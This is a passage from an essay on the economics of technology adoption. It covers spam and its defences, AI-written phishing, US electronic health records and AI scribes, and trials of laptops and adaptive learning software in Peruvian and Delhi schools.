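This revenue was also far below the going rate for sending spam, which press reports put at just under $80 per million messages. Kanich and colleagues inferred that Storm's operators were probably running the pharmacy campaign themselves and did not have to pay that rate. The pharmacy and postcard campaigns used almost identical mixes of addresses, which supports this inference. The researchers controlled only about 1.5 percent of Storm's sending capacity. Scaling up from that share, they estimated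 that the whole pharmacy campaign might earn $3.5 million a year if it ran continuously. They warned against applying the response rate to other campaigns. Still, the margin on this one appears to have been thin, and a small rise in costs could have ended it.

### The cost to everyone else

Rao and Reiley (2012) estimated in *The Economics of Spam* that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year. Spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide, so the cost to other people was about 100 times the revenue. In an earlier draft (2012), they estimated that this ratio was about three times the ratio for car theft.

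The revenue estimate draws on studies such as *Spamalytics*, in which computer scientists infiltrated spammers' operations. The cost estimate covers the time people spend on spam in their inboxes, the legitimate messages they miss because of filters, anti-spam services and extra servers. Hern (2012), in *The economics of spam*, quotes the paper's figure that mail servers needed more than five times the capacity they would have needed without spam.

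Joshua Gans, an economist who discussed the paper at a conference that summer, explained in Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* that the cost estimate depends heavily on one assumption. Users' time accounted for $14 billion of the cost and technology for about $6.5 billion. The figure for time assumes that people spend five seconds on each spam message that gets past the filters and that their time is worth $25 an hour. At about 3.5 cents per message, $14 billion corresponds to roughly 400 billion messages a year. Gans asked other people and concluded that one second was more realistic, which reduces the cost of users' time to $2.8 billion.

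With his correction, the total is about $9 billion, still more than 45 times the spammers' revenue. The ratio also omits costs outside the United States, although the revenue is worldwide. Gans also thought the technology figure was uncertain because it leaves out security companies' gains from the work. Their profits are a transfer from one business to another, but much of the money presumably pays for engineers and equipment that could have been used elsewhere. The exact ratio is therefore uncertain, but it seems safe to conclude that spam destroyed far more value than it earned.

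Chiao and MacKie-Mason (2012) offer the rival view that honest commercial spam is advertising that some people want to receive. Storm's 28 would-be customers presumably wanted the drugs, but the botnet sent its pharmacy messages to 214 million different addresses to find those 28 people. A seller can satisfy a few customers and still waste a great deal of other people's time, and because sending is cheap, the seller has no reason to look for a better way to reach those customers.

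Gans also doubted that spam needed more government attention than other costs of doing business. He argued that if keeping email usable costs between $8 billion and $20 billion a year, that is the price of letting strangers write to each other, and the people who benefit should pay it. Users could avoid much of the cost by accepting messages only from people they know, but then a customer or job applicant could not write to a company for the first time.

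### Law, payments and postage

The CAN-SPAM Act banned false sender information and misleading subject lines. Commercial senders had to include a postal address and stop emailing anyone who opted out. They could send the first message without consent, and the act overrode most stricter state laws. Ordinary recipients could not sue under it. CircleID (2008) complained that the act protected spammers from almost all legal remedies.

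The law changed the behaviour of businesses that authorities could find, which is why ordinary marketing emails now carry an unsubscribe link. It did much less to deter anonymous criminals abroad. A national do-not-email list would have had the same weakness. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, advised Congress against one in 2004, partly because spammers could have used it to find working addresses.

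Legal action worked against some large operations. In October 2008 the FTC persuaded a Chicago court to freeze the assets of HerbalKing, a group reportedly responsible for a third of all spam. In March 2011 Microsoft and its partners shut down Rustock, a botnet of more than a million computers that could send 30 billion messages a day. They had to analyse its software to find the computers that controlled it, then obtain court orders in the United States and the Netherlands to seize them. Spam fell by a third and total email traffic by a quarter, according to Conversable Economist's summary of Rao and Reiley, *The Economics of Spam* (2012). Those figures imply that about three-quarters of email had been spam. But each takedown removed only one network, and criminals could infect more computers.

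Teaching people not to buy from spammers was even less promising. CircleID observed that a spammer who needs only one customer per 12 million messages can stay in business even if 99.9999 percent of people learn to ignore spam.

In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for the part of the business that spammers would find hardest to replace. They collected nearly a billion web links from spam between August and October 2010, traced the shops behind them and placed more than 100 orders. The 76 purchases for which they obtained payment details went through just 13 banks. Three banks handled payments for over 95 percent of the spam-advertised goods in the study.

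Most other services were easy to replace. A spammer who lost a web address could buy another for less than a dollar and choose among thousands of hosting companies. A new account for taking card payments, however, took days or weeks to open because a bank and a card network had to run checks. Few banks would knowingly accept such business, and only Visa and Mastercard reached enough Western customers. The shops also had a reason to deliver what people ordered, because cheated customers could ask for their money back through the card network, which put the shop's account at risk.

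The study did not close any accounts, and over the next four months many of the sellers kept their banks while others switched. In a follow-up, *Priceless* (2012), McCoy and colleagues found that complaints from brand owners to the card networks led banks to close merchant accounts and seriously disrupted some sellers. This pressure works best against spam that sells goods by card and does little against phishing, in which criminals trick people into revealing passwords or opening harmful files.

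Postage would have applied to every kind of bulk email. At a thousandth of a cent per message, someone sending 10,000 messages a year would pay ten cents. Some economists suggested a refundable deposit that the recipient could keep if the message was unwelcome. The deposit would discourage spam but cost little to a stranger with something useful to say.

Such a small sum was difficult to collect because no system linked sending an email to a payment, and almost every provider would have had to adopt one at about the same time. Rao and Reiley also warned that if recipients received the money, spammers would hijack other people's accounts and send themselves thousands of messages. The owner of an infected computer might be billed for a botnet's spam. MIT CSAIL's lecture notes *The economics of spam* suggest that a charge could still greatly reduce spam, because spam is profitable only when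 it is very cheap to send. That seems plausible, but nobody has tested it across the whole email system.

### How filters rescued email

A provider could install a filter without waiting for anyone else. The provider could refuse messages from known spam computers, then score the rest on their wording, links and origin, and put suspicious ones in a junk folder. In the Storm study, mail servers accepted only about a quarter of the pharmacy messages. The researchers also had Storm send the messages to their own test accounts. About 7 in 100,000 reached the inbox at Gmail, 2 in 100,000 at Yahoo and none at Hotmail. All three services stopped nearly every message, though one campaign is too little evidence to rank them.

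Spam filters learn from users who mark messages as spam, so spammers opened accounts and marked their own messages as legitimate. In four months of Yahoo data from 2009, users who had never marked anything as spam cast 63 percent of the "not spam" votes. Providers tried to prevent automated sign-ups with CAPTCHAs, which are puzzles, such as reading distorted text, that people can solve more easily than software. Spammers hired people to solve them, and by 2009 the advertised wage had fallen to about $1 per thousand puzzles. In 2011 Yahoo received 2.5 million sign-ups a day and closed a quarter of the new accounts immediately and another quarter within a week.

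Spammers kept finding ways around these measures, but most spam no longer reached people's inboxes. Rao and Reiley estimated that without private investment in filtering, people would have received 100 times as much spam, at a cost of more than $1 trillion a year. They did not mean the cost estimate literally, because most people would have stopped using email first.

Filtering favoured large providers. A company with hundreds of millions of accounts can detect a campaign from the first few complaints and protect its other users, while a small provider has less information and still needs specialist staff. Reiley and Rao conclude that these economies of scale helped concentrate email among a few companies. Size also protects a provider's outgoing mail from being blocked, a protection that a small company's mail server lacks. According to MIT CSAIL's notes, blocking Gmail, Yahoo or Hotmail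 entirely is impractical, which is why spammers value accounts there.

Gans concluded that neither large email providers nor security companies would gain much from a permanent solution to spam, because good filters help providers attract users and security companies earn money from the continuing fight. This does not imply that they do their work badly, only that they gain more from protecting their own customers than from a remedy that protects everyone.

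Filters also hide some legitimate mail. Suppose someone receives 1,000 spam messages and 200 legitimate ones a month. A filter that catches 99 percent of the spam and misplaces 0.1 percent of the legitimate mail lets through ten spam messages a month and hides two or three legitimate ones a year. A stricter setting might catch 99.9 percent of the spam but misplace 1 percent of the legitimate mail, which would let through one spam message a month and hide two legitimate ones. Missing a job offer can do more harm than years of deleting spam, and the recipient may never learn that the offer arrived.

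### Checking who sent a message

Engineers also worked on the protocol's original weakness. From 2003 they developed standards that let the owner of an internet domain (the part of an address after the @ sign) list the servers allowed to send its mail. Later standards added a digital signature to each message and let domain owners tell receivers how to treat messages that failed the checks.

Email authentication makes it harder to impersonate a bank, but a spammer can register a new domain and authenticate every message correctly. Authentication still helps with filtering because it confirms which domain sent a message, so a filter can use that domain's past behaviour to classify the message.

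Companies were slow to adopt email authentication. A company gained little from authenticating its mail while most receivers ignored the result, and receivers could not reject unauthenticated mail while many honest companies still sent it. In February 2024 Google and Yahoo began to require authentication from bulk senders, which Google defined as those sending about 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts. Filtering had encouraged the concentration of email among a few large providers, which now made a common standard easier to enforce because few businesses could do without access to Gmail users.

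The responses differed in what they changed and in how many parties had to cooperate.

| Response | What it changed | Who had to act |
|---|---|---|
| CAN-SPAM Act | Legal risk for senders whom authorities could find | Congress, regulators, courts |
| Botnet takedowns | Capacity to send spam | Security companies and courts in several countries |
| Payment pressure | Sellers' ability to collect money | Brand owners, card networks, a few banks |
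| Postage | Price of sending | Nearly all providers and senders |
| Filters | Share of spam that people saw | Each provider separately |
| Sender authentication | Ease of forging an address | Domain owners and receiving providers |

Filtering spread fastest because each provider could act alone and its own users received much of the benefit. Payment pressure looked promising because only a few banks and two card networks had to change their behaviour. Postage might have dealt more directly with the cause of spam, but it needed the widest agreement and never got it.

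### Spam since AI learned to write it

Spam still makes up nearly half of all email. The security software company Kaspersky classed about 85 percent of email as spam in 2009 and between 45 and 49 percent in each year from 2021 to 2024. No official body measures the worldwide share, and a company's figure depends on its customers and its definition of spam. These figures also include messages that filters stop, so the share in people's inboxes is much lower.

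Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have also made persuasive writing easier to produce. In *Do Spammers Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2025), Hao and colleagues estimated how much malicious email these systems write. They ran detection software on messages caught by Barracuda, an email security company, and used messages from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to check how often the software mistook human writing for AI. By April 2025, the software classed about half of the spam as AI-written, but only about 14 percent of attempts at business email compromise, a fraud in which a criminal poses as a manager or supplier to obtain a payment. Detection software makes mistakes, and its results don't show whether the AI-written messages fooled more people.

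AI probably saves ordinary spammers little. One person could already write a message and send it to millions, so writing was a tiny part of the cost per recipient. The saving is much larger for targeted phishing, where a criminal has to research each victim. In a 2024 experiment with 101 participants, Heiding and colleagues found that 54 percent clicked on a link in messages that an AI system had researched and written by itself. Messages by human experts did equally well, while generic phishing messages had a click rate of only 12 percent. The sample was small, and a click does not always lead to theft, but the result suggests that criminals can now personalise messages without needing an expert to work on each one.

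Reported losses to business email compromise did not rise suddenly in the first two years after ChatGPT's release. Victims reported losing about $2.7 billion in 2022, $2.9 billion in 2023 and $2.8 billion in 2024 to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. Many victims never report a fraud, and the totals do not separate AI-written messages from others. AI systems have also improved a great deal since 2024, so these figures are weak evidence about their effect today.

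Targeted fraud also weakens the case for charging postage on email. The average reported loss from business email compromise in 2024 was about $129,000, so a charge that would have ruined Storm's pharmacy would make no difference to this kind of fraudster. These messages may also be harder to filter, because a single well-written request for payment lacks the thousands of near-copies that give bulk spam away. Companies can confirm every change of bank details by telephone, but this means training staff and accepting slower payments. Journal editors and software maintainers face a similar demand on their attention from AI-written papers and bug reports.

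### Why defence took longer than abuse

Cheap email was useful to spammers as soon as it existed. An early spammer needed only a computer, a list of addresses and a program to send the messages. Nobody had to retrain staff, rebuild an office or change a law first, and spammers did not need the consent of the people whose time they took. The electric motor, by contrast, brought its largest benefits only after factory owners had redesigned their buildings.

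Spammers did reorganise later. By 2010 some ran botnets, others advertised on commission, and separate businesses handled payments and shipping. But they did so through private deals, often in response to better defences, and each participant expected to profit. Defenders had to coordinate companies, courts and standards bodies, and those involved often gained little from acting alone. The largest email providers began requiring sender authentication about 20 years after it was first proposed.

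The same difference in timing could matter for other technologies, and it fits Jones's warning that weak links may speed up harm while slowing benefits. Email also gives some reason for optimism, because providers contained most of the damage without persuading every user or catching every criminal. They could do this because they controlled the servers that messages had to pass through, and they had a reason to because they competed for users who disliked spam. Where no company stands between attackers and victims, or the company that does has no reason to protect them, defence is likely to depend on slower agreements like those that delayed authentication.

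## Electronic health records in the United States

In 2005, when most American medical records were still on paper, researchers at the research nonprofit RAND estimated that electronic records could eventually save the country about $81 billion a year. Federal subsidies later helped put the systems into most hospitals, but nobody has shown savings on that scale. As with electric motors, the returns depended on reorganisation. American doctors and hospitals had less reason to reorganise than factory owners did, because most of the savings would go to insurers.

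### The 2005 estimate

In *Can Electronic Medical Record Systems Transform Health Care?*, Hillestad, Bigelow and colleagues (2005) collected published reports of savings from electronic record systems, scaled the savings up to the whole country and simulated 15 years of adoption, starting in 2004. As well as storing files, these systems reminded doctors of recommended care and included computerised order entry, in which a doctor types in a prescription or test order and sees a warning if, for example, two drugs interact.

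If 90 percent of hospitals and doctors used the systems, efficiency savings would come to $77 billion a year, including $35 billion from shorter hospital stays and $14 billion from nurses' administrative time. Preventing harmful drug reactions would add about $4 billion. Hillestad later told the Senate that adoption would cost about $8 billion a year and that $80 billion was 4 percent of national health spending (*The Potential Benefits and Costs of Increased Adoption of Health Information Technology*, 2008).

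Hillestad and colleagues stated that these figures were estimates of potential savings, not predictions. They assumed that providers would adopt connected systems widely and use them effectively, and that health care would change in appropriate ways. For example, if nurses spend less time on paperwork, a hospital saves money only if it employs fewer nurses or treats more patients with the same number of nurses. They also interpreted reports of no benefit, or of harm, as probable signs of poor or unfinished implementation. Their sponsors included Cerner and General Electric, which sold medical record systems.

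### The subsidies and RAND's reassessment

In 2006 only 12 percent of doctors and 11 percent of hospitals had health information technology, according to Congressional Budget Office (CBO) figures in KFF Health News' *CBO Finds Health Information Technology Unlikely To Generate Significant Savings*. In 2009 Congress passed the HITECH Act, which paid doctors and hospitals for "meaningful use" of certified systems. A doctor could receive up to $44,000 from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, and from 2015 Medicare reduced its payments to those who did not comply. The incentives totalled more than $30 billion. The share of hospitals with at least a basic system rose from 9 percent in 2008 to 27 percent in 2011 and 84 percent in 2015.

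Partway through this expansion, RAND researchers Kellermann and Jones (2013) compared the 2005 conditions with what had happened. The table summarises their assessment, *What It Will Take to Achieve the As-Yet-Unfulfilled Promises of Health Information Technology*.

| Condition assumed in 2005 | Situation in 2013 |
|---|---|
| Connected systems | The leading systems were not designed to exchange records |
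| Wide adoption | 40% of doctors and 27% of hospitals used at least a basic system |
| Effective use | Few products were easy to use, and studies did not show the promised gains |
| Changes in health care | Most providers still earned a fee for each service |

Kellermann and Jones also pointed out that yearly health spending had grown from $2 trillion to $2.8 trillion. That is weak evidence against the estimate, because spending could have risen even faster without electronic records. The full savings were also expected only after 15 years, and most hospitals had yet to install a system. More informative evidence came in 2016, when most hospitals had one. The National Academy of Medicine's *Information Technology Interoperability and Use for Better Care and Evidence* reported that detailed studies had found benefits in particular uses, but that none had shown a favourable overall effect across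 the industry.

### Why adoption did not bring the savings

Under fee-for-service billing, an insurer pays for each visit, test and procedure. If a doctor cancels a $200 scan because the record shows that the patient had one last week, the insurer saves $200, while the clinic loses $200 in revenue and still has to pay for the record system. Hillestad and colleagues estimated that $23 billion of the yearly savings would go to Medicare and $31 billion to private insurers, and warned that providers who invested would typically lose revenue. Providers had a clearer reason to buy software that helped them bill, and Kellermann and Jones concluded that many vendors' primary goal was to support documentation and billing.

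A doctor can cancel a duplicate scan only if the record of the first is available, and another organisation may hold that record. Competing vendors stored information in different formats, and hospitals had little incentive to pay for connections that would make it easier for patients to go elsewhere. Kellermann and Jones compared the records to frequent-flyer cards, which tie customers to one airline, unlike bank cards, which work in other banks' machines. Some large health systems shared records better, but only within their own networks. Hillestad told the Senate that the Santa Barbara Care Data Exchange, an early attempt to link providers in California, had failed once its initial funding ran out. Providers could collect HITECH's first round of subsidies with little exchange of records.

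Documentation rules also made the systems more burdensome. Under guidelines from 1995 and 1997, Medicare's payment for a visit depended partly on how many details of the patient's history and examination the doctor recorded. Electronic templates made it easy to add these details, which lengthened notes and made the important information harder to find. HITECH required further entries as proof of meaningful use.

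In 2021 Medicare stopped basing payment for office visits on how much history and examination doctors recorded. Nate Apathy and colleagues reported in 2022 that notes had not become meaningfully shorter in the first few months, although doctors had begun to bill for more complex visits. A few months may be too short for clinics to replace their templates and doctors to change their habits.

The systems also moved clerical work to doctors. Doctors who had dictated notes for a typist and handed written orders to a clerk now often entered both themselves. Hillestad and colleagues counted $1.7 billion a year in transcription savings. For doctors' offices, they included a 15 percent loss of productivity, but only for the first three months. If typing notes permanently takes doctors longer than dictating them, a clinic saves a typist's wages but uses more of its most expensive staff's time.

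*Allocation of Physician Time in Ambulatory Practice* (Sinsky et al., 2016) describes a study in which observers followed 57 doctors in four specialties and four states for 430 hours. The doctors spent 27 percent of the office day face to face with patients and 49 percent on electronic records and desk work, or nearly two hours for every hour with patients. Even in the examination room, records and desk work took 37 percent of their time. Twenty-one of the doctors also kept diaries, which showed another one to two hours of work each night, mostly on records.

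The study had a small sample and no comparison group of doctors using paper. Some of the time doctors spent on records was also medical work, such as reading test results. The figures therefore show a heavy burden, but not how much of it the new systems caused.

### Fewer errors and delayed gains

Computerised order entry has the clearest evidence of benefit. In 2013 David Radley and colleagues combined earlier studies and estimated that ordering a drug electronically reduced the chance of an error in that order by 48 percent. At 2008 levels of adoption, this implied about 17 million fewer errors a year in American hospitals, a reduction of one-eighth. Most medication errors cause no injury, so the effect on patients' health was probably much smaller. A poorly designed system can also cause errors, as a 2005 study reported. Hillestad and colleagues knew of that study but assumed that carefully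 redesigned procedures would prevent such errors.

Any effect on deaths seems to have taken time. Sunny Lin, Ashish Jha and Julia Adler-Milstein studied 30-day death rates among Medicare patients admitted to hospital between 2008 and 2013. Each electronic function that a hospital already had in 2008, such as order entry, was associated with a death rate 0.11 percentage points higher at the start, but this difference shrank by 0.09 points a year. Each function added during the study was associated with a fall of 0.21 points a year. The pattern is consistent with staff needing time to learn to use the systems well, though hospitals that installed them may also have been improving in other ways.

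The effect of electronic records on hospital costs also depended on local skills. David Dranove and colleagues found that costs rose at first when hospitals adopted electronic records between 1996 and 2009. After about three years, costs fell at hospitals in favourable locations, such as cities with many information-technology workers, but elsewhere they were still higher after six years. This supports the view that technology needs complementary skills. However, lower costs for a hospital may not mean lower bills for its patients or their insurers.

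### Trials of AI note-taking

AI scribes are a more recent attempt to reduce documentation work. They record the conversation between a clinician and a patient and draft a note, which the clinician checks and edits. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac, Turner et al., 2025) reports a two-month trial that randomly assigned 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) to use Nabla, to use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, or to work as usual.

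Average writing time per note fell by 41 seconds among doctors given Nabla, an AI scribe, and by 18 seconds in the control group, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time and improve physician*. The 23-second difference would save a doctor who sees 20 patients a day about eight minutes. DAX, the other scribe tested, had no clear effect on writing time. Doctors used the tools in only about a third of visits, so the averages may understate the time saved when a doctor uses one. Burnout scores improved by about 7 percent with either tool compared with usual care. Doctors reported that the drafts "occasionally" contained clinically significant inaccuracies, most often omissions or wrong pronouns.

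A University of Wisconsin trial found larger time savings. In *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence to Improve Health*, Afshar and Baumann (2026) randomly assigned 66 clinicians to three groups that started using a scribe at different times. This let them compare each clinician with their own earlier results and with colleagues who were still waiting. The median clinician used the scribe for 71 percent of notes. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that time spent on notes fell by 0.36 hours, or about 22 minutes, per working day. The reduction was still about 20 minutes when Afshar and Baumann excluded the most extreme observations. After-hours work also fell, but that reduction was no longer statistically significant after a similar check.

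In the Wisconsin trial, the share of clinicians with high work exhaustion fell from 56 to 35 percent, but the rise in professional fulfilment was not significant. Participants in both trials knew whether they had a scribe and rated their own wellbeing, so their expectations could explain some of the improvement. The Wisconsin trial also admitted only clinicians who were willing to use the tool. *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States* reviews a third randomised trial, which also found less burnout and less time spent writing notes.

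*Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a systematic review that pools trials with weaker studies, rates the evidence of time savings as low certainty and finds that the tools might have no effect on burnout in a new setting. The trials still make some relief likely, at least for clinicians who choose to use a scribe often. The UCLA trial ended in January 2025, so newer tools may save more time or make fewer mistakes.

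### Whether billing rose

Evidence on billing comes mainly from observational studies. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) compared 698 doctors at the University of California, San Francisco, who adopted AI scribes with 867 who did not. Adoption was associated with a 5.8 percent increase in the units of work that determine Medicare payment, worth about $3,044 a year per doctor. Visits rose by 2.8 percent, so roughly half of the increase came from more visits and half from higher billing per visit. Insurers did not reject more claims. But the doctors chose whether to adopt, so the scribes may not have caused the increase, and the data do not show whether the higher bills reflected extra care, more accurate records or exaggeration.

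Other estimates vary widely. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* puts the extra revenue from additional visits at $167 a month per clinician. Bruce (2026), in *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs*, cites a Peterson Health Technology Institute report in which one health system's revenue rose by $1,004 a month per provider. TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity, reimbursement* describes an analysis of six systems that had adopted scribes, which found a shift towards higher-paying visit codes between 2018 and 2024. Medicare's 2021 rule change also pushed codes upwards during that period, so scribes cannot be the only cause.

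Insurers have made larger claims about AI tools that search hospital records for additional diagnoses to bill. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, which represents health insurers, estimates that more intensive hospital coding cost its member companies $942 million between 2023 and 2025. Digital Trends' *There's another reason to scoff at AI* reports that the American Hospital Association attributes the increase partly to older and sicker patients and better documentation. Both sides have money at stake. The estimate covers the whole increase in hospital coding, whatever its cause, so it gives little indication of what AI scribes in doctors' offices have cost.

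LaPointe (2026) reports in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* that vendors of billing tools blame the billing system itself. They have an interest in saying so, but the billing system's incentives also limited the savings from electronic records. An AI scribe drafts the note that an insurer requires, but it doesn't change the requirement, the fee for each service or the difficulty of exchanging records. If a longer note also supports a higher bill, the clinic has a reason to keep it long. According to a *Policy brief* on scribes and coding, vendors increasingly sell scribes as a way to raise revenue as well as to save doctors' time.

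AI scribes therefore mainly relieve a symptom, but this is still valuable because exhausted doctors may leave the profession or make more mistakes. Saving 20 minutes in an eight-hour day also frees about 4 percent of a clinician's time, enough for a small increase in visits like the one in San Francisco. Wisconsin's health system saved $4.4 million because the number of clinicians using remote human scribes fell from 250 to 35. Such savings reach patients and insurers only if the health system lowers its prices.

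### How a potential saving became a prediction

In September 2005, the Commonwealth Fund's *Wide Use Health Infotech Could Save 162 Billion Year RAND Says* reported that widespread, effective use of connected systems "would slice" $162 billion a year from the nation's health care bill. That figure included possible savings from preventing and managing chronic disease. The article kept RAND's main conditions but changed its "could" to "would". Kellermann and Jones later wrote that the RAND paper had helped energise federal efforts to promote adoption.

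The CBO objected to this use of the estimate before Congress passed HITECH. Its *The RAND health IT study redux* (2008) argued that RAND had measured potential rather than likely impact and had left out studies with unfavourable results. RAND had also compared future adoption with the level in 2004, but some providers would have bought systems without a new law, so a subsidy should get credit only for the adoption it causes. Hillestad nevertheless told the Senate that the estimates were not overly optimistic, partly because they left out savings from billing and claims administration, which he expected to be substantial.

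Part of the 2005 paper's estimate allowed for people failing to do what the technology made possible. With full participation, preventing and managing chronic disease could save $147 billion a year. Hillestad and colleagues reduced this to about $40 billion because many patients do not take their medicines or follow advice about how to live. They did not similarly reduce the estimated $77 billion in savings from efficiency to account for doctors and hospitals that would lose money by becoming more efficient.

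Kellermann and Jones still maintained in 2013 that the benefits should follow once the original conditions were met. They may be right, but their argument makes the estimate hard to disprove, because anyone can attribute a missing benefit to an unmet condition. A forecast also needs a probability that the conditions will be met. If each of the four independently had a 70 percent chance, the chance of meeting all four would be 24 percent. In practice the conditions were linked, since a payment system that rewarded savings would also have given hospitals a reason to exchange records.

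## Laptops and software in schools

From 2008 Peru gave hundreds of thousands of schoolchildren their own laptops, but their scores in mathematics and language did not improve. In Delhi, pupils who used a program that adjusted to what they already knew made about twice as much progress in mathematics as those who did not. The evidence on these school programmes comes from randomised trials, unlike most of the evidence on electronic health records. The trials show fairly clearly whether each programme worked, but less clearly why, because each programme changed several things at once.

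### One Laptop per Child

In 2005 a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology announced a $100 laptop for children in poor countries. Their programme, One Laptop per Child, eventually sold the laptops to governments for about $200 each. It promised that children with a rugged, connected laptop would "get engaged in their own education" and learn by working together. Its principles were that every child and teacher should have a laptop, that children should own theirs, and that a network should connect them. Its website gave little advice on how to use the laptops in lessons or what teachers should do.

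Peru bought the most laptops, about 900,000. Education Week (2012) put the government's bill at more than $200 million. Each laptop cost $200, nearly half of what Peru spent per primary school pupil in 2008. That year, only 7 percent of second-grade pupils met the national standard in mathematics and 17 percent met it in language. The government chose 39 applications for the laptops, including a word processor, games and music programs, and added about 200 electronic books.

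### The first trial

*Technology and Child Development* (Cristia, Ibarrarán and colleagues, 2012) reports a trial in 319 small rural primary schools. A lottery assigned 209 of them to receive laptops in 2009, and the other 110 were the comparison group. The table shows the results after about 15 months.

| | Laptop schools | Comparison schools |
|---|---|---|
| Computers per pupil | 1.18 | 0.12 |
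| Pupils who used a computer at school in the past week | 82% | 26% |
| Pupils who used a computer at home in the past week | 42% | 4% |
| Teachers who took a 40-hour laptop course | about 70% | 7% |

The average effect on mathematics and language scores was practically zero (0.003 standard deviations). The trial was large enough to rule out a gain of more than 0.11 standard deviations, the equivalent of moving a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. Attendance, motivation and the time pupils spent on reading and homework did not improve either.

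The laptops may have had other benefits. Average scores on three tests of reasoning, verbal fluency and mental speed were 0.11 standard deviations higher in the laptop schools, equivalent to about five months of normal development. A difference that large would arise by chance about 7 percent of the time if the laptops had no effect. Most pupils also learned basic operations on the laptop, and they correctly answered about 60 percent of the questions on word processing and searching for information. The researchers did not give this test to the comparison group, who had never used the laptop's unusual software.

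### Ten years later

Teachers may need more than fifteen months to learn to use a new tool, so a benefit could have appeared later. Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Laptops in the Long Run*, using records up to 2019 from 531 other rural schools that had also taken part in a lottery. Second-grade exam scores did not improve as the schools gained experience, and the researchers could rule out an average gain above 0.05 standard deviations. The share of pupils who moved up a grade each year was about one percentage point lower in the laptop schools.

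The researchers also followed individual pupils and found no significant effect on exam scores up to eighth grade, finishing primary or secondary school, or enrolling in university. According to a later summary, *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2026), pupils with laptops were 2.1 percentage points less likely to finish primary school on time, but this estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero effect.

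From 2011 the government also sent laptops to some comparison schools, which had 0.4 per pupil by 2019. This narrowed the difference between the groups and could have hidden a late benefit. But the results were the same for older pupils and earlier years, when the difference in access was larger.

A 2013 survey of 140 of the schools found one lasting gain. Pupils in laptop schools scored about 0.4 standard deviations higher on tests of how to use these particular laptops. Their skills with ordinary computers improved only slightly, and their internet skills did not improve. The survey found no overall improvement in cognitive skills, so the early gain may have been due to chance or may have faded.

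### Why scores did not improve

The most common explanation is that teaching hardly changed. Cueto and colleagues found that in the 2013 survey, teachers in laptop schools reported using computers in class only 0.8 hours a week more than teachers in comparison schools, who reported 3.7 hours. The laptops also had little software for teaching mathematics or language, and teachers had no clear instructions about which program to use for which lesson. This explanation is plausible, but the trials cannot show that the same laptops would have raised scores with better teaching, because the lottery assigned only laptops and not teaching methods.

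Too little training is another possible cause. In the 2013 survey, 63 percent of teachers in laptop schools had received training, compared with 28 percent in other schools, but the teachers in laptop schools had no better digital skills. In the first trial, Cristia and colleagues found no extra progress among pupils whose teachers had taken the 40-hour course. Sending more teachers on the same course probably would not have helped, though regular support in the classroom might have.

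The trials provide even less evidence about internet access, because hardly any of the schools had it when the laptops arrived. Lakdawala and colleagues studied Peruvian schools before and after they were connected, and found gains of 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations after one year and 0.06 to 0.11 after five. The schools were not connected at random, so other improvements in them could explain part of the gains. Still, the larger gains after five years suggest that schools may need years to make good use of the internet.

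Many children also could not take their laptops home, because head teachers wanted to protect the machines or parents feared having to pay for damage. If laptops could help only through home use, extending it to every pupil would raise the estimated effect to just 0.01 standard deviations, but with a margin of error of about a quarter of a standard deviation in either direction.

Pupils often used the laptops for play, but this was probably not the main problem. In the first trial, games made up 18 percent of the programs that pupils opened and music programs another 14 percent. Pupils with laptops still spent as much time on homework and reading as those without. In the later survey, pupils in laptop schools were 14 percentage points more likely to use the machines for entertainment. This may have contributed to the small fall in the share who moved up a grade, but the survey cannot establish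 that.

### Toyama's amplification claim

Kentaro Toyama, a computer scientist who helped found Microsoft's research laboratory in India, argues in his 2015 book *Geek Heresy* that technology amplifies the capacity and intent that people and institutions already have. Computers can therefore help a well-run school with committed teachers a lot, but they add little where teaching is weak. On this view, giving everyone the same technology tends to widen existing gaps.

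Researchers can test the claim if they measure a school's capacity before the technology arrives. Large gains among low-achieving pupils in schools with weak teaching would be evidence against it, unless someone had also added the missing skill or effort. If researchers inferred capacity from the results, the claim would become circular, which is also a risk with absorptive capacity.

The results from Peru only partly fit Toyama's claim. As he would expect, the laptops did not help weak schools, but they also did not raise mathematics or language scores in the stronger schools of the first trial. However, all of these schools were poor and rural, so even the stronger ones may have had too little capacity for the laptops to amplify.

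### Adaptive software in Delhi

The trial in Delhi is a harder test of Toyama's argument. In *Disrupting Education* (2019), Muralidharan, Singh and Ganimian studied Mindspark, a program that chooses exercises based on a pupil's earlier answers. They recruited 619 pupils, mostly in grades 6 to 9 of public schools, and gave about half of them, chosen by lottery, free places at after-school centres. After four and a half months, the lottery winners scored 0.37 standard deviations higher in mathematics and 0.23 higher in Hindi, enough to move a median pupil to about the 64th percentile in mathematics and the 59th in Hindi.

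These averages include winners who rarely came. Attendance averaged 58 percent, or about 50 days. The researchers estimate that attending for 90 days would raise scores by 0.6 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.39 in Hindi, assuming that further sessions are as useful as earlier ones.

The average sixth-grade pupil in these schools was about two and a half years behind the mathematics syllabus, and the average ninth-grade pupil was four and a half years behind. Pupils in the same grade spanned five or six grade levels, so textbook lessons were far too hard for many of them. In the comparison group, the weakest third made no measurable progress during the study. Mindspark addressed this problem by giving each pupil a diagnostic test and then work at or near their own level.

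The two programmes also differed in supervision and time.

| | Peru's laptops | Delhi's centres |
|---|---|---|
| Content | General applications and e-books | Exercises with feedback in mathematics, Hindi and English |
| Level of work | Same material for everyone | Adjusted after each activity |
| Adult's role | Teachers decided how to use the laptops | An instructor encouraged attendance and kept pupils on task |
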